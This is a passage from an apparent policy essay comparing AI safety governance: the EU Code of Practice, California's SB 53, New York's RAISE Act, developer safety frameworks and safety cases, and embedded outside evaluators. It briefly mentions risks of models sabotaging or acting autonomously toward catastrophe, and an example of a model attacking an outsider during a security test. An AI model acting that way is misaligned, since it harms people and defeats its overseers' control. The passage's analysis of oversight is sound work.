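This is closer to a checklist than to structured questioning, because the developer doesn't have to ask a set list of questions about each part, step or command. An appendix supplies useful prompts by listing 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies and 13 other factors that could create a risk. Combining all 37 with the four compulsory risks would produce 148 questions. One would be how a model's access to tools could lead to a cyberattack, which might have prompted somebody to think of a model attacking an outsider during a security test. But the Code doesn't require developers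 to work through the combinations.

The Code next requires "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods", meaning methods for working out how each risk could come about. It doesn't name FMEA, HAZOP or STPA, so one developer could carry out a full STPA while another held a few brainstorming sessions, and the AI Office would have to judge whether the sessions were good enough. The phrase "state of the art" keeps the requirement from going out of date but makes a breach hard to prove.

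Signatories must also follow many fixed rules alongside these open duties. A signatory must give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It must send an initial incident report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and within ten days for a death. It must update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

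The developer makes the most important decision, whether a model's risks are acceptable. It may release the model only if it decides that they are, but it writes the criteria for that decision. For the four compulsory risks, the criteria must include measurable levels of capability, at least one of which the model has not reached. A developer could meet this requirement by setting a very high level, although it would have to justify the choice to the AI Office.

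The Code covers models, not the products other companies build on them, though model developers must consider foreseeable uses and tools. Paying invoices, as the building firm's agent does, is probably not a high-risk use under Article 9, and one builder's loss of £2,000 is certainly not a systemic risk, so neither European duty is likely to cover the agent. Ordinary payment and consumer law still applies, but it doesn't require an analysis like the one in the STPA table.

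### Publishing a plan in California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first attempt to regulate the most powerful models, a 2024 bill called SB 1047. Its successor, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. An analysis for the California State Assembly called it "very light-touch", with transparency as its main tool. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it identifies, assesses and reduces catastrophic risks (Latham & Watkins), but the law doesn't prescribe a method for identifying them.

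California's SB 53 sets fixed rules for who has to comply and when. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later modifications. According to Longterm Wiki's *SB 53*, the duties of large developers start at $500 million in revenue, and developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger.

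The European threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations. It measures how much computing a developer used, although the danger comes from what the model can do. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to comply with it. In a statement published with the Code, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. They want the Commission to raise it or find a measure that tracks capability better.

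New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it closer to California's law and gave the state's Department of Financial Services the power to make detailed rules (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

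Large developers in New York will have to "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks, as Davis Polk puts it. This resembles the offshore regime, in which the operator's own safety case becomes a set of rules for its platform. But having to follow its own framework gives a company a reason to write it vaguely. A developer that promises 20 days of testing breaks its promise if it stops after ten, while one that promises "appropriate testing" can probably defend stopping at either point. HSE can refuse to accept a vague offshore safety case, whereas a framework published in California or New York doesn't need anyone's acceptance.

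The penalties are also small. California's legislature cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million per violation (California Legislature), and New York cut its maximum from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones (AI Law Wiki). A developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue earns $1 million in less than an hour. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the same developer could be fined about $300 million, even for just giving the Commission misleading information or refusing access to a model. The American laws probably depend more on embarrassment than on fines. Embarrassment may work on a company whose customers care about safety, provided its framework is specific enough for someone to notice a breach.

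### Developers' frameworks and AI safety cases

Several developers wrote safety frameworks before any law required them. When Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024, 16 companies had committed to publishing one, and four (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic) had done so. The frameworks identify dangerous capabilities, explain how the company will test for them, set thresholds, and outline the precautions it would take above each threshold. That description doesn't include FMEA, HAZOP, STPA or any other set hazard analysis method.

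Capability tests can't reveal gaps in a company's own controls, such as those that Carlucci and colleagues found in developers' published documents. Companies may use hazard analysis internally. Signatories of the Code have to tell the AI Office how they identify risks, so the regulator can find out whether they use it, even if the public can't.

A framework is a plan for all of a company's models, while a safety case is an argument that one of them is safe. The safety case must also justify the framework. If the developer argues that a model stays below every threshold, it must also explain why a model below those thresholds is safe. Saying that it ran the best available tests is not enough. The reviewer starts by assuming the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise.

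Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for a model that anyone can use through a free online account. The last column adds a question that a reviewer might ask about each part:

| Part of the case | Example | A reviewer's question |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The case allows for a year of expected improvements from better prompts and supporting software. After that, the developer needs a new one. | What if customers find those improvements in three months? |
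| Objective | The yearly chance of causing an event that kills 1,000 people is below one in ten million. | What about harms that kill fewer people? |
| Argument | The model can't cause such an event because it stays below a series of capability limits. | Could several weaker abilities add up to a dangerous one? |
| Evidence | Test results, reports from outside testers and forecasts of improvement. | Did the testers try hard enough to bring out what the model can do? |

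The developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and the board or a regulator decides whether to release the model. A reviewer who first sees the case after the developer has announced a launch date will find it harder to recommend a delay.

The closest thing to a published case is probably Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It argued that the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Anthropic published it with a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The report covered only that kind of risk, so it was not a full argument that the models were safe to release.

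Developers may have more complete documents that they have not published. The Code requires a signatory to write a report before releasing a model, with a detailed justification of why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and the conditions under which that justification would fail. This report is a safety case in most respects, but the developer has to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary for assessing or reducing the risks.

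### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments begin mainly with broad principles, which leave much to developers at first. Regulators and third parties would closely oversee how companies apply these principles, and governments should urgently hire people who can do this. As safety practices mature, officials would replace more of the principles with rules, though some requirements could be rules from the start.

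The Code's provision on testing time shows how a principle might become a fixed rule. The Code requires that testers have enough time, and adds that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. A developer that allows five days hasn't automatically broken the Code, but it will need a good explanation. If 20 days proves sensible over several years, officials could make that minimum compulsory.

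One objection to vague principles is that they favour the company. Suppose the Code said only "enough time" and a developer allowed two days. The developer knows the model better than the AI Office does, can afford more lawyers, and could argue for months about what "enough" means while the model stays on sale. Companies also gain from working out the details themselves, because their practices may later become the official standard.

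Schuett and colleagues assume that developers' incentives are not aligned with the public interest, so their proposal pairs principles with close oversight. They also assume that regulators have limited expertise but are better placed to judge a company's practices than to write detailed rules. This second assumption is plausible for some failures. An official who couldn't design a good test for cyberattacks might still notice that a developer tested its model without the tools that customers will give it. She would find it much harder to tell whether a sophisticated test had missed something.

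They also assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, that many safety practices are new, that developers are best placed to improve them, and that developers can cope with legal uncertainty. They accept that anyone who rejects these assumptions might reasonably want more rules. The assumption about legal uncertainty is fair for Google but much less so for a start-up that sells payment agents.

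The "principles first" proposal also depends on someone writing the rules later. New York has given that job to a particular office. Europe has been slower, and by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested technical standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament Research Service. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter recommended reviewing it regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Without a schedule like that, regulators could easily adopt principles and never write the rules.

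### Outside assessors

Close oversight requires people with access inside the companies. In October 2026, Anthropic described new terms for METR in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR staff have access much like that of employees, which Anthropic compares to the way bank examiners work inside a bank. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

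OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works on an agreed set of topics and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

These arrangements give outsiders a much better view than a published framework does. They don't give them an inspector's powers:

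| | Offshore inspector | EU AI Office | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the access comes from | Law | Law | The company's agreement | The company's agreement |
| Must approve before launch | Yes | No | No | No |
| Can impose or seek penalties | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| What the public can read | Little of the safety case | A summary, where necessary | Reports with narrow redactions | Reports, perhaps redacted or delayed |

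The comparison with bank examiners overstates the authority of METR's staff, because examiners get theirs from the government. If METR's staff found a serious flaw the day before a launch, they could tell Anthropic and write about it later, but Anthropic would still decide whether to launch.

The assessors do better on publication. Reports from METR or Apollo could give researchers firmer evidence than they have on British safety cases, as long as redactions don't remove the important parts. The Code offers a useful benchmark for delays, since a signatory that gives independent evaluators access to a released model normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days (about six weeks).

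The AI Office has stronger legal powers than the assessors, but it doesn't approve models in advance. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls (Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025)), although AICEP's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) says that enforcement starts a year later for models already on sale when the duties began. A developer doesn't have to submit its report until the model's release, and can send the full version up to 15 business days late if the Office has an interim report and believes the developer is acting in good faith. Millions of people could therefore be using the model before the Office receives the full report.

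The Office may also be short of staff. The chairs of the safety chapter called for 100 people in its AI safety unit and 200 to implement the whole Act, and urged the Commission to copy the British government's unusually high pay for technical experts. Outside assessors could do some of the work. The Code requires developers to have qualified outsiders test a model before release, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or an early search finds nobody suitable. The developer must then pass on any available reports from those outsiders, subject to confidentiality. The AI Office could use a finding by METR or Apollo to open an investigation, which neither organisation can do itself.
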